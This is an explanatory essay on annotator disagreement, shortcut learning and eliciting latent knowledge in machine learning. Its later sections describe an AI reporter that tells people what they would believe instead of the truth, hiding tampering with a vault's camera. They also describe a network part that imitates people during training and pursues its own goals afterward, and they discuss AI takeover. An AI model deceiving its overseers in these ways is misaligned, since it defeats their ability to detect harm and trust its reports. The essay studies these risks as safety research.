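A split vote doesn't show what caused it. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) identified ten sources of disagreement in 450 ChaosNLI examples and 60 others without a majority label. Some come from ambiguity in the text. In one example, a speaker complains that a place, possibly a stadium, isn't large enough and says that about 40,000 people squeezed in. Whether it follows that the place "doesn't hold many people" depends on what counts as many, and three of the original annotators chose entailment while two chose contradiction.

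Other disagreements arise because the instructions are incomplete. One premise says that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built something for her father, who served as Mughal Prime Minister. The hypothesis says that her husband held that office. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences refer to the same prime minister, but neutral if the two men could have served at different times. Of the 100 annotators, 31 chose contradiction and 45 chose neutral. The other 24 chose entailment, which looks like careless reading.

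Annotators can also agree because they overlook the same detail. In one example, the premise is that 58% of a company's hospital beds are empty, and the hypothesis adds only "said the report". The premise mentions no report, so a strict reader would choose neutral, yet 97 out of 100 people chose entailment. Jiang and de Marneffe found that annotators overlooked small additions in other examples too. High agreement therefore does not prove that annotators applied the definition the designers intended.

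### Disagreement about values

People can also understand a text and the instructions the same way but disagree about what is acceptable. Toxic language is the standard example. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites 2022 work by Sap and colleagues showing that annotators' identities and beliefs influence how they judge toxic text. It also notes that words white annotators consider harmless may offend Black or Asian annotators. A majority vote then depends on who the annotators are. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, who argue that the vote can be systematically wrong when members of the group a statement targets are a minority of the annotators.

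Muhumuza and colleagues studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 test posts with disagreement, 405 (42.6%) were split only between hate speech and offensive. That is somewhat more than the third one would expect if disagreement were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels.

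HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice, which gives some evidence about why they disagreed. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58.2% had highlighted largely the same words, meaning that at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. Some had highlighted exactly the same words. These pairs had apparently noticed the same thing but set different thresholds for calling it hateful. However, each post had only three annotators, so a two-to-one split may still be one person's mistake. The dataset also has no information about annotators' backgrounds, so it cannot show whether the different thresholds come from culture, politics or personal habit.

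### Training on the votes

The simplest way to keep disagreement is to train on the distribution of labels instead of the majority vote. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, did this with reinforcement learning. They had a language model with 7 billion parameters write out a probability for each label, and rewarded it according to

reward = H̃(p) × [1 − D(p, q)]

where p is the annotators' distribution, q is the model's, and D is the Jensen–Shannon distance. H̃ is the entropy divided by its maximum, which gives contested examples a larger reward. With three labels, it is 0.63 for the parachute example and 0.23 for the headphones.

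On ChaosNLI, the model trained on label distributions had an average distance of 0.181 from the human distribution, compared with 0.477 for the same model trained on majority labels. Before any training the distance was 0.375, so training on majority labels made the model worse at representing disagreement. The model trained on distributions was also better at predicting the majority label, with 76.8% accuracy against 69.9%. Gains were smaller on emotional speech, where the distance fell from 0.580 to 0.544.

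Most of the improvement in distance came from using the distribution as the target, since a version without the entropy factor reached 0.192, with 73.6% accuracy. It is unclear why the entropy factor helps, because the training method divides the rewards for each example by their spread, which should cancel almost any factor they share.

Muhumuza and colleagues had less success on HateXplain. They trained one BERT classifier on majority labels, another on label distributions, and a third with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, then averaged the third classifier's outputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, except for the last column, which gives the model's average confidence when it was wrong about posts whose annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

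| Training target | Posts with agreement | Posts with disagreement | Offensive posts with disagreement | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1 | 57.9 | 45.4 | 71.0 |
| Label distribution | 80.2 | 57.7 | 46.2 | 64.8 |
| Individual annotators | 82.6 | 54.5 | 24.5 | 49.5 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training cannot fix the problem and that projects must change how they collect labels, for example by using a graded scale of harm. The accuracy figures support this only weakly, because accuracy compares each prediction with a single label. When labels split two to one, the majority label is also the most probable label in the distribution, so there is little reason to expect a model trained on distributions to score higher. The lower confidence is useful, though, because a moderation service could send uncertain posts to a person.

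### Modelling individual annotators

A label distribution records how many people chose each label, but not who they were. Deng and colleagues gave a model this information by learning one set of numbers for each annotator and another that summarises the labels the annotator gave to other examples. The model combines these with the text to predict that person's label. Performance improved significantly on six of eight datasets, with gains of 4% to 17% on four that had more than 50 annotators. Knowing who the annotator is helps here because the aim is to predict a particular person's judgement, whereas in the study by Geva and colleagues, a gain from knowing who had written an example was a warning sign. Deng and colleagues tested on the same annotators they had trained on, so their results don't show how well the method works for people who have labelled nothing.

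The method also needs many labels per person. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied four annotators who had explained their NLI labels in writing. After the researchers removed much of the influence of the sentences being labelled, a classifier could identify who had written a single answer 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it received the average of 50 answers by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. People evidently have stable habits that are hard to detect in any one answer, although some are habits of writing, such as the length of an explanation, rather than of judgement.

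Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts how each annotator would label a new post and combines these predictions into a collective decision. The people running the system decide how much weight each demographic group receives. A forum might give half the seats on a simulated jury to members of the group that a post targets. Majority voting also gives groups different weights, but those weights depend on who happened to take the annotation job. Jury learning requires someone to choose the weights openly, though it doesn't determine which weights are right. Muhumuza and colleagues could not try the method on HateXplain because it requires data on annotators' backgrounds.

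### Asking language models to predict disagreement

Repeated human labels are expensive, so a project might use a language model to estimate how people would vote on a label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests this on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. It compares DeepSeek-R1 models, whose reasoning was trained with rewards that a program can check, with RLHF models built on the same base models, at sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters.

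On the examples where annotators were most divided, with between a third and a half of them in the minority, the models trained with checkable rewards came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. On randomly chosen examples, the results were mixed. Reasoning itself probably did not cause the poor result on the divided examples, because RLHF models did better on them in 70% of comparisons when they reasoned step by step. Making the DeepSeek-R1 models reason longer brought little reliable improvement.

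Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a model trained with checkable rewards and an RLHF model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the first model's output focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them in the same way, while the RLHF model's output took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on mathematics and code, where each problem has one right answer, may encourage this assumption. Small models trained on thousands of human labels often predicted disagreement better than either kind, so repeated labels are still worth collecting for now.

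### The case for better instructions

Some researchers would remove much of this disagreement before modelling it. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that every labelling task contains noise from inattention, fatigue and unclear guidelines. They recommend practice rounds, short tasks and small pilot studies in which researchers check whether a clearer instruction would settle each disagreement. When annotators count how often the name "Susan" appears in a document, any disagreement is an error because there is one right answer. But annotators have to draw on their own beliefs to identify sexist language, and there Kraus and Kroll would keep the disagreement that remains.

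ChaosNLI itself provides evidence for this view. Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, point out that its annotators were not explicitly told to assume that both sentences describe the same situation. In one SNLI example, the premise describes a black race car starting up in front of a crowd, and the hypothesis describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five original annotators chose contradiction, which is correct if both sentences describe the same event, but if they describe unrelated events, the answer is neutral.

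Chen and colleagues checked 500 ChaosNLI examples from SNLI and 500 from MultiNLI. In about 47% of the SNLI examples and 46% of the MultiNLI examples, they found it unclear whether the two sentences referred to the same thing. Some of the changed majorities may therefore reflect a missing instruction rather than opinions that the original five votes missed. Chen and colleagues did not collect new labels with the instruction added, so the number is unknown. The missing instruction also cannot explain the disagreement in the remaining examples, which did not have this ambiguity.

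Stricter instructions can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who classified television programmes by how violent they were and worked hard to make their annotators agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

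## Why a trained model settles on a shortcut

Even if the annotators understood the instructions and labelled every email correctly, many different rules would produce those labels. Whether the model learns the intended rule or a shortcut depends on the data, the training method and, to a surprising degree, chance.

### Four sets of decision rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain the problem with a toy task in which a neural network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. A person would go by shape. The paper sorts the possible decision rules into four sets, each contained in the one before:

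1. All rules, including useless ones. "Answer 'star' if the picture contains a white pixel" calls every picture a star.
2. Rules that are right on the training pictures. Some of these only memorise individual pictures and fail on new ones.
3. Rules that are also right on a random test set. Going by shape, by location or by the number of white pixels all work here.
4. The intended rule, which is still right when the stars and moons change position or size. Only shape works here.

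A random test split cannot show whether a network learned shape or location, because the test stars are in the same corners as the training stars. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on this task, and it easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When they moved the stars and moons to other corners, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, so it had learned location. Nothing in the training data could have shown that this rule was wrong. The network's design also mattered. A convolutional network looks for the same patterns everywhere in a picture, so it could not have taken this shortcut. Similarly, when the example answers used to train a chatbot fit several different values, the answers alone don't determine which values it learns.

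### What a test score can hide

In the inbox example, suppose half of 1,000 test emails are urgent, and the company's phone app adds the line "Sent from the app" to every message. Customers in trouble tend to use their phones, so the line appears in 475 of the 500 urgent emails and only 25 of the others. A model that marks an email urgent whenever it contains the line is right in 950 cases, a test accuracy of 95%.

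If a software update then puts the line on a random half of all emails, the model correctly classifies 250 urgent emails and 250 others, or 50%. If the update instead puts the line on only the emails that used to lack it, the model is right only on the 50 emails it used to get wrong, or 5%. A model that recognised trouble from the content with 95% accuracy would stay at 95% in both cases.

The two models score the same on the original test set. If some customers describe their problems so badly that the intended rule is only 93% accurate, the shortcut scores higher, and an engineer who chooses by test score will choose the shortcut.

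### Cues that come with the data

A shortcut depends on a cue that predicts the label. Some of these cues come from annotation artifacts, but many have nothing to do with how annotators work. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, and Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

The best-studied medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), in which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to detect the disease in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as showing pneumonia, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without (0.5 for guessing).

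On new X-rays from the same two hospitals, Mount Sinai and the NIH, the network's AUC was 0.931, but on X-rays from a group of hospitals in Indiana it was 0.815. Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC was only 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It partly used a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

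Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause. They drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only each hospital's share of the pneumonia cases.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted the disease, the higher the test score and the lower the score in Indiana. The same happened when the NIH had the higher rate. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, although the Indiana data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The original network still scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than networks trained on one hospital alone (0.725 and 0.756), but anyone relying on the 0.931 would have expected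 too much of it.

A model's performance can fall even if it hasn't learned a shortcut. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 classifier whose AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a later set of patients from the same institution. Without an experiment like the one above, it is hard to tell whether a cue the classifier relied on had disappeared or the later X-rays were harder to read.

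### Too few counterexamples

Cues in text can be just as reliable. In MultiNLI, the natural language inference dataset, a hypothesis that reuses the premise's words is usually entailed by it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models learn this as a rule. They defined three versions, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** predict entailment if all the hypothesis's words are in the premise. This fails for "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
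- **Subsequence:** predict entailment if the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise. This fails for "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** predict entailment if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise. This fails for "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The other two rules are right about 95% of the time, like the line in the inbox example. A model may not learn much even from the exceptions, because in 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and a model can handle those with a second crude rule about negation.

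McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs where the rules give the right answer half the time. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The models were nearly always right when the rules worked, but when the rules failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases. Guessing would give 50%. BERT, which scored 84% on MultiNLI, got 0% on pairs such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". People recruited online were right 76% of the time on a sample of HANS, and they did about equally well whether or not the rules worked. Three linguists averaged 97%.

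Other tests had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects, so it probably had the information it needed. But training on MultiNLI did not lead it to use that distinction for inference. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, about 8% of the original total, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's score on MultiNLI rose slightly.

The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added examples. In one experiment, the researchers left out passive sentences whose correct label was entailment, but kept passive sentences with the opposite label. BERT then mislabeled every sentence of the missing type, probably because it had learned a new shortcut from the added examples, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

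### A preference for simple features

A model can learn a shortcut even when a better rule is available in every training example. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made artificial data in which each example has 50 features. One feature is simple, with low values for one label and high values for the other, so a single threshold can separate them. But this feature is random in 10% of examples, so a rule based on it can be at most 95% accurate. Each of the other 49 features predicts the label perfectly, but the pattern is more complicated because the two labels alternate across seven bands of values.

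Networks trained on this data had a test accuracy of about 95%, which fell to 50% when the researchers randomised the simple feature. The networks had relied on one imperfect feature and made no use of the 49 perfect ones. This almost exactly matches the inbox example. The networks could learn the complicated features, since they reached 100% when the simple one was missing. When it was present, they got between 98% and 99.9% of the training examples right, so they had apparently memorised most of the cases where the simple feature failed.

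A second experiment used pictures that each showed either a handwritten 0 above a photo of a car or a handwritten 1 above a photo of a truck. Several standard image networks reached 100% accuracy, and swapping the photos at random didn't change their answers. One of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photos.

Cross-entropy loss helps explain why a model settles on a shortcut, because the gradient of an example's loss with respect to the model's score shrinks as the prediction approaches the label. Once a simple feature has brought the probability of the correct label to 0.99, the gradient's size is only 0.01, and the example does little to teach the network anything else. Geirhos and colleagues also point out that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

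It is less clear how far the result extends to ordinary data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that the early demonstrations used partly artificial data because "feature" has no general definition, and they rigorously establish the effect only for small networks. Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple features. This is plausible for HANS, where checking for shared words is easier than working out who paid whom.

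Engineers can't just remove the preference for simplicity, because it is also useful. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often credit it with helping networks generalise, since a simple rule is more likely than a complicated one to hold for new examples. The preference causes problems when the simplest rule that fits the training data is not the one the designers wanted.

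A model's confidence is a poor warning sign that it has learned a shortcut. The networks in Shah and colleagues' experiments remained confident even when the complicated features contradicted the simple one. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) similarly reports that spurious correlations in language models undermine methods for detecting false statements, including those based on confidence.

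### Equally accurate models that behave differently

Sometimes the training data do not favour any one rule, and which rule the model learns depends on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave differently once people use them.

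To test for this, they trained 50 copies of an image network on ImageNet, a large collection of photos sorted into 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets random choices such as the network's starting values. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same photos, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photos barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Two copies gave different labels to an average of 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photos that show familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, compared with 16% on the ordinary test set.

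This differs from the pneumonia case, where using the hospital as a cue improved the test score. The spread in the copies' results suggests that the training data did not determine which rule they learned. If a shortcut were the best rule for that data, identically trained copies should all fail in much the same way. D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences between ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease. The differences were larger on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

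They therefore recommend stress tests, which check whether a model still shows the specific behaviour its designers need when conditions change. For instance, a hospital could test its eye model on images from a new camera, but only if someone has thought of the camera as a possible problem.

### When more information makes an imitator worse

A model that drives a car also affects what it sees next, which creates another kind of shortcut. In imitation learning, a model trains on recordings of an expert and learns to predict the expert's actions, which serve as the labels. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that brakes whenever the light is on predicts the recorded actions well. On the road, that model never brakes, because the light stays off until it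 does. If the dashboard were covered in the training recordings, the model would have to learn to brake when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

The paper reports another group's results from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One driving model saw only the current scene, and an otherwise identical one also received the car's recent path. The extra information improved predictions of the expert's actions in held-out recordings, but average collisions rose from 3.38 to 6.49 and the number of times someone had to intervene from 1.30 to 2.94. The collision counts varied widely, but the model that received the path also drove only about half as far.

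De Haan and colleagues produced the same effect deliberately in the video game Pong by displaying the player's previous action on the screen. The imitator predicted held-out actions better than one without the display but scored worse when it played. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes this as a widespread problem in which imitators given past observations learn to repeat the last action. An expert driver usually does the same thing from one moment to the next, so repetition predicts the recordings well, but it fails when the driver needs to react.

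De Haan and colleagues propose training a model that can work with different sets of possible causes, then finding the right set by asking the expert about selected situations or by letting the model act and measuring the result. Both methods require information beyond the original recordings. So does *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where the human was looking. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), causal confusion also affects models that learn from preference comparisons. Reward models for chatbots also pick up wrong cues.

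### Whether larger models outgrow shortcuts

Much of this evidence comes from models that are small by current standards. A model pretrained on a large part of the internet has been trained on examples of cows on beaches and has learned a good deal about grammar, so it might have less need for shortcuts.

Some pretrained models have made real gains. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a larger image model, pretrained on 300 million images. It was 55.5% accurate on pixelated photos, almost three times as accurate as the smaller network, and its copies differed less from one another on this test. They still differed far more than on ordinary photos, and on low-contrast photos they differed more than the smaller network's copies did. In language inference, RoBERTa did much better than earlier models on the hard part of SNLI.

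Scale does not remove the cues from the data, however. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) compared 89 image models on photos with and without the usual cues, such as otters in and out of water. All 89 did worse overall without the cues. The gap was largest for CLIP models, which learn from a great many captioned web images. Very different models also had trouble with the same categories, which suggests that the training data matter more than the training method.

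For *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues tested models that answer questions about images. They collected 124 misleading cues, such as an open umbrella in a sunny scene when the question is about the weather, and generated ten images for each. On ordinary questions, the older open model LLaVA-1.5 scored 64.0% and OpenAI's o3 scored 85.5%. On images with a misleading cue, they scored 24.6% and 50.0%, while guessing would give about 41%. o3 was right about twice as often as LLaVA-1.5 on the misleading images, but its accuracy still fell by 35.5 points, compared with 39.4 for LLaVA-1.5.

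These figures do not measure how often such cues cause errors in practice, because Yang and colleagues selected cases where the cues did harm. They started from the questions, out of 55,911, that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept only cases where the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three strong models by 30 points or more. Stronger models have also since replaced all of those they tested. Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its accuracy on the misleading images from 43% to 58%. Fine-tuning a smaller model on some of the cues raised its accuracy on unseen cues from 35% to 78% but lowered its overall performance by about 14 points, so some of these cues evidently help on ordinary questions.

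Pretrained language models can also learn new shortcuts during fine-tuning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned three sizes of the language model OLMo-2 on about 21,600 examples of facts. Each type of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models on the same facts in the original pattern, in a paraphrase, and in the pattern for another type of fact. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

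| Parameters | Original pattern | Paraphrase | Pattern for another type of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 | 53 | 42 |
| 7 billion | 92 | 75 | 51 |
| 13 billion | 94 | 84 | 40 |

Larger models did much better on paraphrases, but they were not consistently better when the pattern belonged to another type of fact. The models had learned to associate the pattern with the type of answer. The models still gave the expected answer about 90% of the time when antonyms replaced key words in the original pattern and changed its meaning.

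The experiment deliberately makes the shortcut unusually attractive, so Shaib and colleagues also tested models without this extra training. They rewrote the instructions for a language inference task with synonyms, then replaced them with instructions written for other tasks. OLMo-2's accuracy fell from 61% to 46%, but the much larger Llama 4 Maverick's fell only from 84% to 81%. On a sentiment task, both OLMo-2 and GPT-4o showed signs of the shortcut.

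The word-overlap rules also persist in large language models. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) cites 2024 work by Yuan and colleagues in which the models relied on all three rules that HANS tests. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), training meant to defend language-model agents against attacks damaged their basic abilities, which the paper connects to shortcut learning. Larger and better-trained models depend less on many familiar cues, but a narrow set of new examples can still teach them a shortcut.

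### Training for the worst-off group

If designers know which cue is misleading, they can change what training rewards. In the inbox example, the labels and the app's line divide the emails into four groups. The shortcut is right for the 475 urgent emails with the line and the 475 non-urgent emails without it. It is wrong for the 25 urgent emails without the line and the 25 non-urgent emails with it. Its average error is 5%, but its error in the worst group is 100%.

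Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore train the model to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over models: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

By this measure the shortcut is a terrible rule, even though it does well on average.

At first the method did little for two of the three datasets. A large network can fit every training example, including the exceptions, which leaves almost no loss to reduce in any group. The method worked once the researchers stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by ending training early. The table compares ordinary training with worst-group training that ended early. The cue for bird type is the background, the cue for hair colour is gender, and the cue in MultiNLI is negation words.

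| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | Worst-group training: average | Worst-group training: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 97.3 | 60.0 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Blond or dark hair | 94.8 | 41.1 | 91.8 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 | 65.7 | 81.4 | 77.7 |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 12 to 47 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points. That is probably a good trade for a company that needs to catch every kind of urgent email.

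The method requires knowing the cue in advance and whether it is present in each training example. It also requires some examples in which the cue fails. The bird dataset had only 56 waterbirds on land among its 4,795 training images, and without them the method would have had no such group to protect. The method can't protect against a cue that nobody has identified. The hair-colour groups were based on gender, but Wang, Moayeri and colleagues later found signs that a model trained on the same photos could also use skin colour.

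Their own method helps find such cues by using an existing network to identify the visual features that matter most for each category. A person then looks at a handful of images to decide which of those features are misleading. Retraining the last layer of a model on images with the weakest misleading cues narrows the gap with little loss of accuracy. The person's judgement is essential because the same feature can be misleading for one category and correct for another. Water, for example, is a poor reason to label an image "otter" but a good reason to label it "lakeshore", and the labels themselves don't record that difference.

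## What a model copies when the annotator is wrong or cannot tell

A model that avoids every shortcut and predicts the annotators' labels perfectly, even on new inputs, also predicts their mistakes. Suppose a customer mentions in a calm email that the battery of a new device feels warm. The annotators do not know that this fault can cause fires, so they mark the email "not urgent". A language model whose pretraining data included the manufacturer's safety notices may contain this information. The company would want the model to use it, but training on the label rewards the model for answering as the annotators did.

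In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask which of two rules a model would learn from human answers. The model could become a direct translator, which reports what it has worked out by translating its internal picture of the situation into human terms, or a human simulator, which says what a human would say. Both rules give the same answers and have the same training loss on questions that people answer correctly, but their answers differ where people are wrong or cannot tell.

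### The SmartVault

The report's main example is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, in which an AI system protects a diamond. The system's predictor takes video from a camera and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high score.

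Many of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can only judge them by the video. If a sequence lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or feeds the camera a false picture, the video looks the same as it would if the diamond were safe, and nothing in the search rules out such a sequence.

But the predictor can forecast the false picture correctly only if its calculations somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They imagine training the reporter on cases that people fully understand, such as those where a weaker AI is in control and its attempts at tampering are obvious.

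Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". A direct translator looks up the diamond's coordinates and checks which description fits. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions alone. Both give the right answer in the training cases. But if a thief takes the diamond and the camera falsely shows it in place, then when asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

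### Why more labels do not separate the two rules

Adding easy cases does not help, because both reporters answer them correctly. Adding hard cases can make things worse, because annotators who are fooled by the tampering label the case "yes", which is the human simulator's answer.

Suppose annotators label 1,000 questions and get 20 of them wrong in a predictable way. A human simulator can match all 1,000 labels, so its loss can approach zero. A reporter that always gives the true answer matches only 980. Its loss is lowest when it gives each of its answers a probability of 98%, for an average cross-entropy of −0.98 log 0.98 − 0.02 log 0.02 = 0.098, or 98 in total. With 10,000 questions and the same error rate, the total is 980. Even if training starts with some preference for honest answers, the extra loss from answering honestly grows with every batch of labels. Random errors don't give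 the human simulator this advantage, because it can't predict them either.

Christiano and colleagues mostly set annotators' mistakes aside, because the problem remains even when every label is correct. They look for data that a human simulator would get wrong. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the case. Suppose a person could find a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator exploits one of them. An onlooker who thinks of only three others will miss the tampering, and so will a reporter that simulates this onlooker.

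But a reporter could simulate a more careful person who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would then match the operator's labels without being honest in general. It would still miss tampering that depends on something no human knows, such as a fact about transistors that lets harmless-looking actions corrupt the computer's memory.

Before people label the data, AI assistants could teach them more about such things. But the reporter might then simulate these better-informed people, and the vault's AI might still have learned things that the assistants could not explain with a similar amount of computing power. The report also considers having people adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, so people could not use it to answer the question. Better labels make the human simulator harder to fool, but none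 of these methods guarantees an honest reporter.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for methods of training a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. *ELK prize results* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes 197 proposals, of which 32 won between $5,000 and $20,000. In one winning proposal's example, a thief raises a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of an undisturbed room. People watching the video notice the screen if it goes up slowly, but not if it goes up between two frames. At some speed, the answer of a "human simulator", which says what a human would believe, therefore jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. The answer of a "direct translator", which reports what the model knows, stays the same, so training could penalise sudden jumps.

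The method has trouble measuring how much the situation has changed because it has to rely on the predictor's internal state, which may not vary smoothly with the world. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what it represents. The Center also gives counterexamples to the other main families of proposals.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible case where it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. Their counterexamples show that correct labels don't guarantee honest answers, but not that real training usually produces human simulators.

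### Which rule is simpler

Optimists expect training to favour honest answers. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and a model that already represents where the diamond is may need only a short translation to report it. A human simulator needs more, because it has to represent what people notice, how they reason and where they go wrong. Christiano and colleagues themselves find this argument plausible at first sight. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) makes a similar case for language models. If a model can write complicated code, it probably also represents whether the code does what the user asked. Human labels then only need to draw out what the model already represents.

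However, a language model pretrained on human text can already predict what people say. It may only have to apply this ability to the annotators to become a human simulator, whereas to report honestly it needs a translation for each concept people ask about. So which rule is simpler depends on what the model has already learned. Several of the Alignment Research Center's counterexamples assume that simulating people is much simpler than translating, but the Center doesn't measure how often that is true.

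Also, simplicity helps the honest rule only when both rules fit the labels equally well. When the labels contain predictable mistakes, the other rule fits them better because it reproduces those mistakes.

### Imitation as a safe target

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend imitation on other grounds. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would let humanity die out if they had such control. A model that took control and let humanity die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced model trained to imitate people will probably imitate them well, so Cohen and Hutter conclude that it would very likely not cause human extinction.

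Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments to the contrary. In one, David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "achieve the goal in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve the goal as a human would". A model might therefore treat the people in its data as perfect planners, and take their plans to extremes that those people never would. Cohen and Hutter reply that human behaviour is easy to distinguish from perfect planning. Even people who work very hard on something do not first take over the world to make sure they succeed, so the data are evidence against Krueger's simpler rule.

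A second argument, adapted from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, supposes that part of the network has its own goals. This part lets the network imitate people during training, so that training leaves it unchanged, and pursues its goals afterwards. Cohen and Hutter reply that some other part of the network must be doing the imitation. The scheming part would only approve the result, which contributes nothing, so further training should turn it into something more useful. They concede that this reply depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

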